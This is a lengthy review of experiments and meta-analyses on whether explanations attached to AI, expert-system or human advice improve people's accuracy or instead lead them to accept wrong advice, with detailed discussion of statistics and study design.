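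When participants initially disagreed with the AI, arguments for its advice raised accuracy by 10–19% if trust was low, and reasons to doubt the advice raised it by 8–20% if trust was high. Across all initial disagreements, the gains were generally smaller. Showing arguments for the advice every time worked less well and made doctors less accurate.

The results may have been better partly because a trust rating, unlike the AI's confidence score, carries information about the person. But some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw an argument in favor, and Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause reduced overreliance among trusting users even without an explanation. The method also requires asking people for a rating after every case, because the researchers' estimates of trust from behavior alone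 were too inaccurate to identify when trust was high or low.

### How the design limits the conclusions

Bansal and colleagues chose recommendation plus confidence as their baseline because it is stronger than a bare recommendation. It is also easy to provide, since most AI systems can produce a confidence score. The experiment therefore shows that explanations added little when people already had a useful confidence score. It doesn't show whether explanations would improve on a bare recommendation, which was the comparison Lai and Tan made with hotel reviews. Explanations might also help more where the confidence score is poor. RoBERTa's scores were unreliable at first, and the researchers had to correct them.

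The experiment had many participants, but everyone on a task saw the same items, so all the evidence about wrong advice comes from 23 AI mistakes: eight on beer, eight on books and seven on the LSAT. A few unusually obvious or subtle mistakes could change the result for a task, and adding participants would not fix this. The result on books may differ because of which eight mistakes happened to be in the set. Leaving out ambiguous reviews made it possible to score answers objectively, but in practice people may want help most with ambiguous cases.

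The LSAT explanations made the AI's mistakes especially hard to detect. An author skilled at making arguments sound good wrote the case for each wrong answer and matched its style to the case for the right one, so participants couldn't spot a mistake by noticing that its explanation was clumsy or unusually long. The arguments also had no connection to how the AI had reached its answer, so they couldn't expose a flaw in its reasoning the way a highlighted blemish outside the lung would. The harm on the LSAT is therefore evidence about persuasive arguments, and may not apply to explanations that reveal what a program did. But the harm also appeared with the beer highlights, which came from the AI's own calculation.

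Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the AI. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) reports how a sample of about 400 participants described their strategies. Of these, 47% said they started from the AI's recommendation, 25% said they decided first and then compared, 22% said they mostly ignored the AI, and 6% said they mostly followed it. Among those who had explanations, about 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% said they used them to read faster. People may not know or accurately report how much the AI influenced them, so the 6% figure is weak evidence that overreliance was rare.

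The time saved could be a benefit in itself, but Bansal and colleagues evaluated only accuracy. They also caution that their results may not apply to experts such as doctors, or to other kinds of explanation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) gives some support to the second caution. Its AI was right on 62.5% of cases. People who saw similar examples outperformed both the AI and unaided people on two tasks, while feature-based explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong advice.

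## What later experiments and meta-analyses found

The results of Bansal and colleagues suggest two separate claims. The weak claim is that explanations do not make people more accurate than the recommendation alone does. The strong claim is that explanations make people accept more wrong advice. If people simply ignored explanations, the weak claim could be true and the strong one false. It is also possible for only the strong claim to be true, because people who agree more often with a mostly accurate AI can make fewer mistakes overall while accepting more of its errors.

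Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, are relevant to the weak claim. Evidence on the strong claim has to come from individual experiments that count wrong recommendations separately.

### Average effects on accuracy

To combine experiments with different tasks, meta-analysts divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 would mean a gain of just over one percentage point.

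Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine articles with usable data on classification tasks, which provided 11 comparisons of explained and unexplained advice and 999 observations. The average effect of adding explanations was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), so there was no detectable benefit.

The results also varied a lot between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in another study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The largest benefit came from an experiment on type 1 diabetes. The largest harm came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), in which people saw the AI's predictions with or without decision rules explaining them. The predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but adding the rules did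 not improve them further.

This first meta-analysis provides less evidence about reasons than its title suggests, because it counted a confidence score as an explanation. Some of the 11 comparisons therefore tested the effect of showing people a number rather than a reason. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues was left out of the comparison because everyone in it who had an AI also saw its confidence.

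*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) drew on three times as many articles. The 27 articles included 7,706 participants in comparisons of explained with unexplained advice, and some of the unexplained advice came with a confidence score. The average effect of explanations on task performance was 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16), which is statistically significant but tiny, about one percentage point if scores vary as much as they did in the used-car experiment. Explained advice had a much larger effect compared with no AI at all (0.52, interval 0.28 to 0.76), so most of the benefit came from the recommendation.

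The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe how a case would have to change for the AI to give a different answer.

Even the gain of one point may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after assignment. Explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, compared with 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

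This pattern is a good reason to lower the estimate, but Haag rated only four studies as high-risk. Weak methods also do not always exaggerate the benefit. When Haag compared explained advice with no AI, the effect was larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

### Whether teams with explanations beat their best member

The largest of the three meta-analyses, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), examines the harder question of whether a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, the teams did worse than their better member, with an effect size of −0.23 (interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, which is not a significant difference.

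These two figures come partly from different experiments, with different tasks and participants, so they are weaker evidence about explanations than comparisons within a single experiment. For example, researchers may be more likely to add explanations to tasks where teams struggle. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same papers, found that explanations were associated with better results when participants also received feedback.

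Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than whether there was an explanation. The team beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and they recommend that researchers spend less effort on explanations and more on questions such as how to divide the work.

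Nearly all of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. For an automated update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people without it, and by more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But in the smaller set of experiments that also measured the AI alone, teams still did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

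The result on explanations comes from a comparison with people who had no AI, so it is not clear evidence against the weak claim. If explanations only led people to defer more, they would produce the same pattern whenever the AI performed better than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over unaided people when the AI was stronger than the person. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and describe these results as exploratory.

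None of these meta-analyses combines data on how often people accepted wrong advice. The same small gain in joint accuracy can come from an explanation that makes people accept more wrong advice or from one that helps them catch it, as the earlier example showed.

### Acceptance of wrong advice when experts disagree with the AI

The most striking evidence for the strong claim since Bansal and colleagues' study comes from a start-up competition. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. They asked 228 evaluators, including 72 experts, to screen 48 real submissions to a health equity challenge. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether a submission was good enough to advance.

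The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. Evaluators worked without AI, with its recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of these three conditions. The rationale was a plausible argument for the recommendation, much like the arguments that Bansal and colleagues wrote for LSAT questions. It did not describe how the model had reached its recommendation.

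An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, separates objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which depend on personal judgement. Written rationales raised agreement with the AI by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria, for experts and non-experts alike. In the same experiment, they made no significant difference when the AI recommended failing a submission on objective criteria, or when it recommended a pass.

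One possible reason is that evaluators could check objective claims against the application. Lane and colleagues recorded mouse movements and found that evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason for failure were more likely to override the AI, especially when they had a rationale. However, the researchers did not assign evaluators to click more, so those who already doubted the AI may have looked harder for reasons to reject its advice.

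The 2025 paper also reports that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations. This figure appears to compare them with evaluators who had no AI. If so, it does not measure what the rationales added.

The researchers had experts rate all the submissions, because nobody can look up whether a start-up deserved to advance. By these ratings, people with either form of AI help selected better submissions than people without it. Adding rationales did not improve the selections further.

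Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, described the effect on wrong advice in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. He counted a recommendation as wrong if it said to fail a submission that the experts rated highly. Evaluators overrode about 80% of these recommendations when they saw no rationale, but only 40% when they saw one.

If these figures are right, rationales tripled the rate at which evaluators accepted the AI's wrong rejections, from 20% to 60%. Average quality could still have stayed level if such rejections were rare, or if rationales also persuaded evaluators to turn down more weak submissions. But Ayoubi's figures are round numbers from a conversation, and the AI could have been wrong about at most 48 submissions, so a few unusual ones could have strongly affected the results.

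The definition of a wrong recommendation also has limits. It covers good submissions that the AI recommended rejecting, but not poor ones that it recommended passing, where rationales had no detectable effect on agreement. The experts' ratings are also opinions. A submission they rate highly could fail one of the objective criteria, and recommending its rejection would then be correct under the competition's rules. The drop from 80% to 40% is therefore best read as a large fall in how often evaluators sided with the experts against the AI.

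### Acceptance of wrong advice about car prices

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had clearer right answers because three car experts had judged every price in advance. Written arguments raised agreement with right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while recovery from wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%.

The small fall in recovery does not confirm the strong claim, because the researchers' estimate of how explanations affect the odds of overriding wrong advice ranges from a 31% reduction to a 20% increase. If the recovery rate is 40% without explanations, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 32%, which would be serious overreliance, to about 44%, which would be a modest improvement.

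The result also does not show that people became better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations raised agreement with right advice by 4.7 points and with wrong advice by 2.3, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.387). Mishra and colleagues describe the effect as more targeted because the change was significant when the AI was right and not when it was wrong, but a significant result and a non-significant one do not necessarily differ significantly from each other.

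In the same experiment, half the participants saw separate verdicts on the photographs and technical details, and the effects of these verdicts support the strong claim more firmly. The researchers did not class the verdicts as explanations, but participants could take them as reasons for the recommendation. Seeing the verdicts raised agreement with right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered recovery from wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically significant, though the second only narrowly (p = 0.040).

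The whole effect came from listings on which the two verdicts agreed. For these, showing the verdicts raised agreement with right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered recovery from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing conflicting verdicts changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no guide to whether the recommendation was correct. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so they were not independent opinions.

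Participants who had both the written arguments and the separate verdicts agreed with right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who had neither. They rejected wrong advice 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%. Agreement rose by 9.6 points for right advice and 8.4 points for wrong advice, which is close to the equal increase expected if the arguments and verdicts only persuaded people.

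### Inspection tasks in which explanations helped

A factory experiment provides the clearest counterexample to both claims. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) recruited a full shift of workers at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker checked 200 product images for defects, such as missing components. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the areas the AI identified as defective.

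Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on defective and faultless products. Workers achieved 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with heatmaps, slightly above the AI's own 95.6%. Those with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions (98.6%, compared with 93.5%) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9%, compared with 86.4%). Both groups took about five seconds per image.

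Designers hoped explanations would work this way. A worker who sees a marked spot can compare it with the same spot on the faultless product. The task may have been unusually favourable, since workers already caught most of the AI's mistakes without help, but it copied a real job at the factory.

The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists followed more of the right predictions with heatmaps (82.1%, compared with 72.4% without), but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). The drop in overruled predictions could be chance, because the AI was wrong on only a minority of the X-rays. If the drop is real, the experiment contradicts the weak claim and supports the strong one.

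Following the AI more often cannot fully explain the radiologists' improvement with heatmaps. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmap group did better only on healthy X-rays. The reported averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of these without heatmaps and 77% with them. The AI cleared about 93%, so following it more often would help on healthy X-rays. But it found only 71.4% of lesions, so radiologists who followed it indiscriminately would have missed more of them. Their detection rate did not fall, which suggests they were at least somewhat selective about when to follow the AI.

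### How often each claim holds

The weak claim describes the average experiment well. Taken literally, "no gain" is slightly too strong, since Haag's overall estimate is just above zero, but the low-risk studies put the average benefit at about half a percentage point on the used-car scale. There are exceptions: heatmaps improved accuracy in both inspection tasks, and highlighted words improved it for fake hotel reviews, where people could do better just by deferring to an AI much more accurate than they were.

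There is less evidence on the strong claim. The table compares recovery from wrong advice with and without the added information, in the experiments that report both. The hotel-review figures come from the 2023 experiment by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues and show the share of people who kept a correct first answer.

| Task | Information added | Recovery without it | Recovery with it | Strength of the evidence |
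|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Highlighted words | 71.9% | 69.5% | Could easily be chance |
| Used cars | Written arguments | 40.0% | 37.7% | Could easily be chance |
| Used cars | Separate verdicts | 41.9% | 35.8% | Statistically significant |
| Start-ups | Written rationales | About 80% | About 40% | Large, but from few cases and an informal account |
| Chest X-rays | Heatmaps | 57.7% | 50.8% | Uncertain |
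| Electronics | Heatmaps | 86.4% | 96.9% | Statistically significant |

Recovery from wrong advice fell in five of the six comparisons, but a significance test supports only one of these falls. In the three tasks of Bansal and colleagues, recovery also fell on beer reviews and the LSAT but rose on book reviews, and none of these changes has a significance test. Explanations therefore increased acceptance of wrong advice more often than they reduced it, but few experiments establish this firmly, and explanations had the opposite effect in the electronics factory.

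These comparisons are not a random sample of tasks, so the count doesn't show how often explanations cause harm in ordinary use. Researchers who suspect overreliance are probably more likely to report results for wrong advice separately.

The non-significant results are also weak evidence against the strong claim, because most experiments are too small to test it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recovery from 40% to 35%, an experiment would need about 1,500 judgements of wrong advice in each group, and more if people or cases vary greatly. The used-car experiment had 480 in each group. Since the AI is usually right, an experiment can have plenty of data on overall accuracy but too little to show whether explanations made people miss more of the AI's mistakes.

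## Reasons given by human advisers and expert systems

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people use advice, and in the 1990s researchers began testing whether explanations made people more willing to accept advice from computer programs. Their experiments suggest several ways a reason might raise acceptance, but provide much less evidence about wrong advice, because few of them measured acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

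### The judge-adviser experiment

In a judge-adviser experiment, one person, the judge, makes a decision after receiving the opinion of another, the adviser. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the years of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again with their own estimate and an adviser's, and gave a final estimate. A computer drew the adviser's estimate at random from 50 that other people had given in an earlier study. Students earned a small bonus for each final estimate with a below-average error, but did not learn the right answers during the experiment.

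Yaniv measured the influence of the advice with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

In one question, students estimated when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first answers 1905, sees that the adviser said 1830, and settles on 1885. The student has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, so the weight of the advice is 20/75, or 0.27. The weight is 0 if the student ignores the advice and 1 if the student adopts it completely. It is undefined if the advice matches the first estimate.

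The average weight in the experiment was also 0.27. The students and their advisers were about equally accurate, so there was little reason to favour one over the other, and Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. The canal opened in 1869, so the student who moved to 1885 would be off by 16 years, while one who split the difference would be off by less than two. But students often did not split the difference. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of cases and 0.7 or more in 22%. *Seeking advice*, a later study of how people gather opinions, calls the underweighting of advice the most consistent finding in the field.

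The advice still reduced students' average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Adding 0.17 to every weight, to bring the average up to 0.44, would have reduced the errors by only another 3–6%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

When a question has two possible answers, the weight of advice can only be 0 or 1, so the average weight is the share of disagreements in which people switch to the adviser's answer. This share is *r* in the blind-adoption model. In the hotel-review experiment of Schemmer and colleagues, people without explanations switched in just under 30% of disagreements, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which is close to Yaniv's 0.27. People can therefore underuse an adviser overall and still accept a good deal of wrong advice.

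Yaniv later separated good advice from bad in an experiment with 76 people. The computer generated the advice by shifting each person's first estimate by 15 to 75 years, towards the truth in half of the cases and away from it in the other half. People gave the helpful advice an average weight of about 0.34 and the unhelpful advice about 0.28. The difference was statistically significant, so people could tell the two apart to some extent, but their final estimates were barely more accurate than their first ones. The advisers in these experiments gave numbers without reasons.

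### Why people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, argue that people discount advice because they know their own reasons for an opinion but not the adviser's. Someone who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may be relying on a half-remembered school lesson about the British Empire, but they don't know why the adviser said 1830.

Yaniv found some support for this account. The half of the students whose initial answers were more accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half, presumably because the more accurate students could recall more evidence for their own answers. Yaniv considers two rival explanations, that people think too highly of themselves and that they feel committed to what they have already said. But Yaniv and Kleinberger had found that people give more weight to better advice, which neither explanation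 easily accounts for.

If people discount advice because it comes without reasons, supplying reasons should move them further towards the advice, and better reasons should move them more. An adviser who is wrong will often have weaker reasons, and a judge who notices this will reject more wrong advice than before. But if the reasons for wrong answers look as good as the reasons for right ones, people should accept more of both. The LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues came close to the second case, because one of the researchers wrote an equally polished argument for every answer.

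There is also evidence against this account. *Context of advice*, a review of research on discounting, describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues secretly switched people's own answers with the advice. People still favoured the answer they believed was theirs, even though their original reasons supported the other one. Part of the discounting therefore seems to come from wariness of other people's opinions, which giving reasons may do little to remove.

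### Gut feeling and market research

*The Effect of Intuitive Advice Justification on Advice Taking* (Tzioti, Wierenga and van Osselaer, 2014) tests whether the kind of reason matters. Tzioti's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, contains the same research and describes three experiments with Dutch business students.

In the first, 76 students played junior product managers who decided how strongly to recommend launching a brand of potato chips in Italy. They read a summary of the market and moved a slider between 0% (definitely no) and 100% (definitely yes). A colleague then gave three reasons for the launch, including that Italians are keen on American products, and the students moved the slider again.

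All the students read the same three points. For some, the colleague introduced the points with phrases such as "My gut tells me", and for others with phrases such as "The market research data tell me". A third group read them without an introduction. Tzioti calculated the weight of advice by treating the colleague's recommendation as 100%.

The average weight was 0.16 without an introduction, 0.31 with references to data and 0.03 with references to intuition. A student who began at 60% would end up at about 66% with no introduction, 72% if the colleague mentioned data and 61% if the colleague mentioned a gut feeling.

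Tzioti reports p = 0.04 for each of the two comparisons with points given without justification, but these tests appear to be one-sided. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.07, so the evidence that mentioning data is better than giving no justification is suggestive at best. The evidence for a difference between data and intuition is much stronger.

Two more experiments varied the colleague's seniority. One used the same chips. The other asked students which of two unreleased films a studio should distribute, a task that students in a separate test had rated as less structured. Every group in both experiments received justifications.

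| Task | Adviser | No justification | Intuition | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, first experiment | Junior colleague | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Chips, second experiment | Junior colleague | – | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Chips, second experiment | Senior colleague | – | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Films | Junior colleague | – | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Films | Senior colleague | – | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Students ignored a junior colleague's intuition about chips but took a senior colleague's seriously. For films, they gave a senior colleague's intuition more weight than data. Tzioti suggests that people doubt intuition unless something else, such as experience, makes it credible. A later experiment, *Advisor gender and advice justification in advice taking*, also found that American online workers and Brazilian professionals generally valued analytic justifications more than intuitive ones.

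These results count against the idea that any reason raises acceptance, which Tzioti had considered because of a well-known experiment on requests to use a copying machine. An unconvincing reason may be worse than none. But it took little to convince students. The phrase "the market research data tell me" indicates that evidence exists but reveals none of it. If mentioning data did double the weight of the advice, it did so without letting students check whether the data supported the launch or tell good advice from bad.

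An adviser's confidence can have a similar effect. According to *Trust is a two way street*, a paper on why some advisers are more persuasive than others, people expect confident advisers to be more accurate, even when the advisers exaggerate their confidence to persuade them. Yet confidence has little or no relation to accuracy. The corrected confidence scores in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were a better guide to accuracy.

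### Explaining a claim and believing it

Reasons may also change how people think about the claim itself. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after being asked to explain why it might be true or to imagine it happening. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) give the example of people who imagined Gerald Ford winning a US presidential election.

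Koehler argues that people do such a task by temporarily assuming the claim is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, evaluate evidence and look for information, so they consider alternatives less. Anything that makes people treat a claim as true, even briefly, should therefore raise their confidence in it.

Bansal and colleagues cite Koehler's review as a precedent for their own results. The mechanism might also apply to the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues. A buyer might read that a car is overpriced because of its mileage and suppose for a moment that this is right. The buyer then looks through the listing for other signs that the price is too high and finds a scratched bumper, but does not consider that the car has a new engine. The buyer is now more confident that the car is overpriced, even though the price may be fair. Since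 most listings have both good and bad features, this could happen whether the AI was right or wrong.

The precedent is imperfect because Koehler's review concerns people who produced explanations or imagined scenarios themselves. A person who reads somebody else's explanation can reject it without supposing that it is true. Tešić and Hahn describe a broader body of research in which providing an explanation for an event consistently raised confidence in the event, and they add that people find some explanations, such as simple ones, easier to believe. These findings make it more plausible that reading an explanation is enough to raise confidence, but they don't show whether readers go through the steps Koehler describes.

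A recommendation without an explanation may already produce part of the effect. Koriat and colleagues report that specifying a possible outcome makes it seem more likely, although the bias is particularly strong when people also imagine or explain the outcome. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) compared people who saw an adviser's estimate before making their own with people who saw it afterwards. The illusion in their title is a false sense that one's own judgement has confirmed the adviser's. Comparing recommendations with and without explanations would measure only what the explanation adds to the effect of the recommendation itself.

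Koehler's account also implies that people should be harder to persuade when they have to consider an alternative. In the pilot by Bansal and colleagues, two-sided highlights did less harm than one-sided ones when the AI was wrong, which fits this prediction.

### Explanations in expert systems

An expert system is a program that gives advice using rules and other knowledge from human specialists. Developers began adding explanations to these programs in the 1970s with MYCIN, which advised doctors. They hoped explanations would help users reject wrong recommendations and make them less reluctant to accept right ones. Researchers who later tested explanations mostly pursued the second aim.

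Some users of computer advice would have been more accurate if they had accepted more of it. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, describe experiments in which students ignored a program's good advice even when they could see that it was outperforming them and had money at stake. (A DSS, or decision support system, typically gets its advice from a statistical or other model, whereas an expert system uses a store of knowledge.) Businesses that used forecasting software often made its forecasts worse by adjusting them.

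Gönül and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation by content. Suppose a program tells an auditor that a company has set aside too little money for unpaid bills:

- A trace lists the steps the program took. It might report that 12% of the bills were more than 90 days overdue and that this triggered a particular rule.
- A justification gives the underlying theory, for example that customers who are three months late often turn out to be unable to pay.
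- A strategic explanation describes the overall plan, such as checking the largest customers before the smaller ones.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared these three kinds of explanation. They noted that developers considered explanations one of the most important features of an expert system, but that there was little evidence at the time that explanations influenced users. They had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated auditing system and measured how explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications had the largest effect.

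Traces are the easiest kind of explanation to produce because a program can record its steps as it runs. Developers used them most often. But a trace shows only that the program followed its rules, so it doesn't help an auditor who doubts that overdue bills are a good guide to unpaid ones. A justification addresses that doubt. It is also closer to the written arguments that Bansal and colleagues and Lane and colleagues showed people.

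Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields that, like auditing, involve important judgements whose correctness people cannot readily check. The difficulty of checking matters for overreliance. An auditor can assess whether an argument is sound but may have no quick way to find out whether its conclusion is true, whereas the factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' experiment could compare a marked spot with a faultless product. Ye and Johnson's experiment had only 20 participants, a small basis for generalising to other professions.

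Darlington's review of explanations in medical and other expert systems reports that they can improve decisions and lead users to follow recommendations more closely. The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that including justifications improved most of users' ratings of a system. Users even rated the system easier to use, although the justifications did not make it so. They seem to have thought better of the whole system, which would make them more inclined to accept its advice regardless of what a particular justification contained.

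### Length and confidence in forecasting

Gönül and colleagues tested whether longer and more confident explanations are more persuasive. Each of 116 business students in Turkey saw 30 graphs of stock prices and, for each one, a forecast of the next price and a range that should contain it 95% of the time. The students could keep or change either one. The accompanying explanations were short (up to a line and a half) or long (four to five lines), and worded either confidently ("certainly") or tentatively ("may have").

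The reasons were fictitious. One explanation attributed a price rise to a new government subsidy, but the researchers had generated the prices from a trend and random noise and presented them as real. A standard statistical formula had produced the forecasts. The explanations therefore had nothing to do with the prices or the forecasting method, and were an early equivalent of the invented arguments in the LSAT experiment.

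| Explanation | Point forecasts changed | Ranges changed | Average change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 42.0% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Short, confident | 42.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, tentative | 44.7% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Long, confident | 41.3% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

Neither the length nor the confidence of the explanations had a detectable effect on the point forecasts. For ranges, students who saw long, confident explanations changed the width least, but students who saw short, tentative ones left the most ranges unchanged. In their summary, Gönül and colleagues describe long, confident explanations as more effective for ranges, but they conclude that their results support neither hypothesis. The few significant differences are less certain than they look, because the analysis treated 3,480 forecasts from only 116 people as independent.

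The researchers asked 47 of the students to rate how useful each explanation was, and these ratings were much more closely related to acceptance. Students changed 26.9% of the point forecasts when they found the explanation helpful, 41.3% when they saw no real value in it and 54.8% when they found it misleading. Their final forecasts had an average error of 16.0% after explanations they rated helpful and 26.6% after those they rated misleading.

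Gönül and colleagues infer from this that explanations persuade people through the information they contain. However, the causation may run the other way, since a student who disagreed with a forecast would probably call its explanation misleading. The link with accuracy may arise because some of the price series were three times as variable as others, and a student looking at an erratic graph might both distrust the explanation and make a larger error. The explanations were fictitious, so any gain in accuracy probably did not come from learning about the stocks.

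Every student in this experiment saw explanations, so it cannot show whether an explanation raises acceptance. Gönül and colleagues cite only one earlier experiment, by Lawrence and colleagues, that compared forecasts with and without explanations. In that experiment, people accepted forecasts more often when given an explanation, whether it described the forecasting technique or what the forecast meant for the series.

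### Differences between these advisers and AI

Human advisers have reputations to protect. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A colleague who cites nonexistent market research risks being caught, so others have some reason to believe the research a colleague cites. An AI can lose its reputation too, as it did with some of the people who read book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, but those readers had feedback after every review. A person screening job applications or start-ups may not learn for years, if ever, whether the AI's advice was good.

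People can also question a human adviser. A contribution to *Decision-making for a social world*, an online discussion of advice and argument, cites research in which pairs of people combined their opinions very well if they could exchange reasons. A judge who doubts the market research can ask how many Italians took part and whether they had tasted the chips, and a vague answer would be informative. Chatbots can answer such questions, but in most of the AI experiments described so far, participants saw a fixed explanation and could only accept or reject it.

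Human advisers usually base their advice at least partly on the reasons they give. If a doctor recommends an operation because of a shadow on a scan, the patient can generally assume that the shadow influenced the recommendation. A trace from an expert system offers similar assurance because it records rules the program applied. The arguments in the LSAT experiment and the written rationales in the start-up competition offered no such assurance. People who have learned from human conversation that giving reasons is a sign of a reliable adviser may treat it as one even when it isn't.

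The older experiments show that some reasons make people more willing to take advice. The larger gap in this evidence is that most of the experiments cannot show how much of the additional acceptance was a mistake. Nobody could say whether the chips should have gone on sale in Italy, and Ye and Johnson deliberately studied a field in which correct answers are hard to establish. Gönül and colleagues knew the later prices, but did not report whether explanations made students more likely to keep a bad forecast. Yaniv separated helpful from unhelpful advice, but gave no reasons for the advice. Jaap Dijkstra's experiments are an exception, because they used an expert system that argued for the wrong conclusion.

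## Explanations that contain no information

A placebic explanation, named after the placebo, is phrased as a reason but tells the person nothing new. If people accept advice more often with such an explanation than with none, the phrasing alone is enough to persuade them. That would help explain overreliance, because people cannot use an explanation with no content to judge whether the advice is right.

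### Requests at a copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested the effect of an empty reason on 120 adults at the City University of New York. An experimenter waited until someone was about to use a copying machine and then asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and others heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush".

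The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The researchers counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as large if the other person had fewer.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% agreed (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

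The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Langer and colleagues explain this by a script, a routine that people have learned from similar situations and can follow without thinking. The script here is to agree when somebody asks for a small favour and gives a reason, even a poor one. When the favour is larger, people have a motive to consider the content of the reason.

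The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. For small favours, the two groups that heard a reason agreed significantly more often than the group that heard none. But the gap between the empty reason and no reason amounts to five people, and an exact test of those two groups alone gives p = 0.08. For large favours, the advantage of the real reason was not quite significant either. The size of the favour also depended partly on the person at the machine, because anyone with only a page or two to copy was always counted as facing a large favour.

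In another experiment, the researchers sent 40 secretaries a memo containing only a request or demand to return it to a room that did not exist. Nine of the 10 secretaries who received an unsigned request, the form that most of their memos took, returned it. Of the 30 who received a memo that was signed or worded as a demand, 18 returned it. The difference is significant only by a one-sided test.

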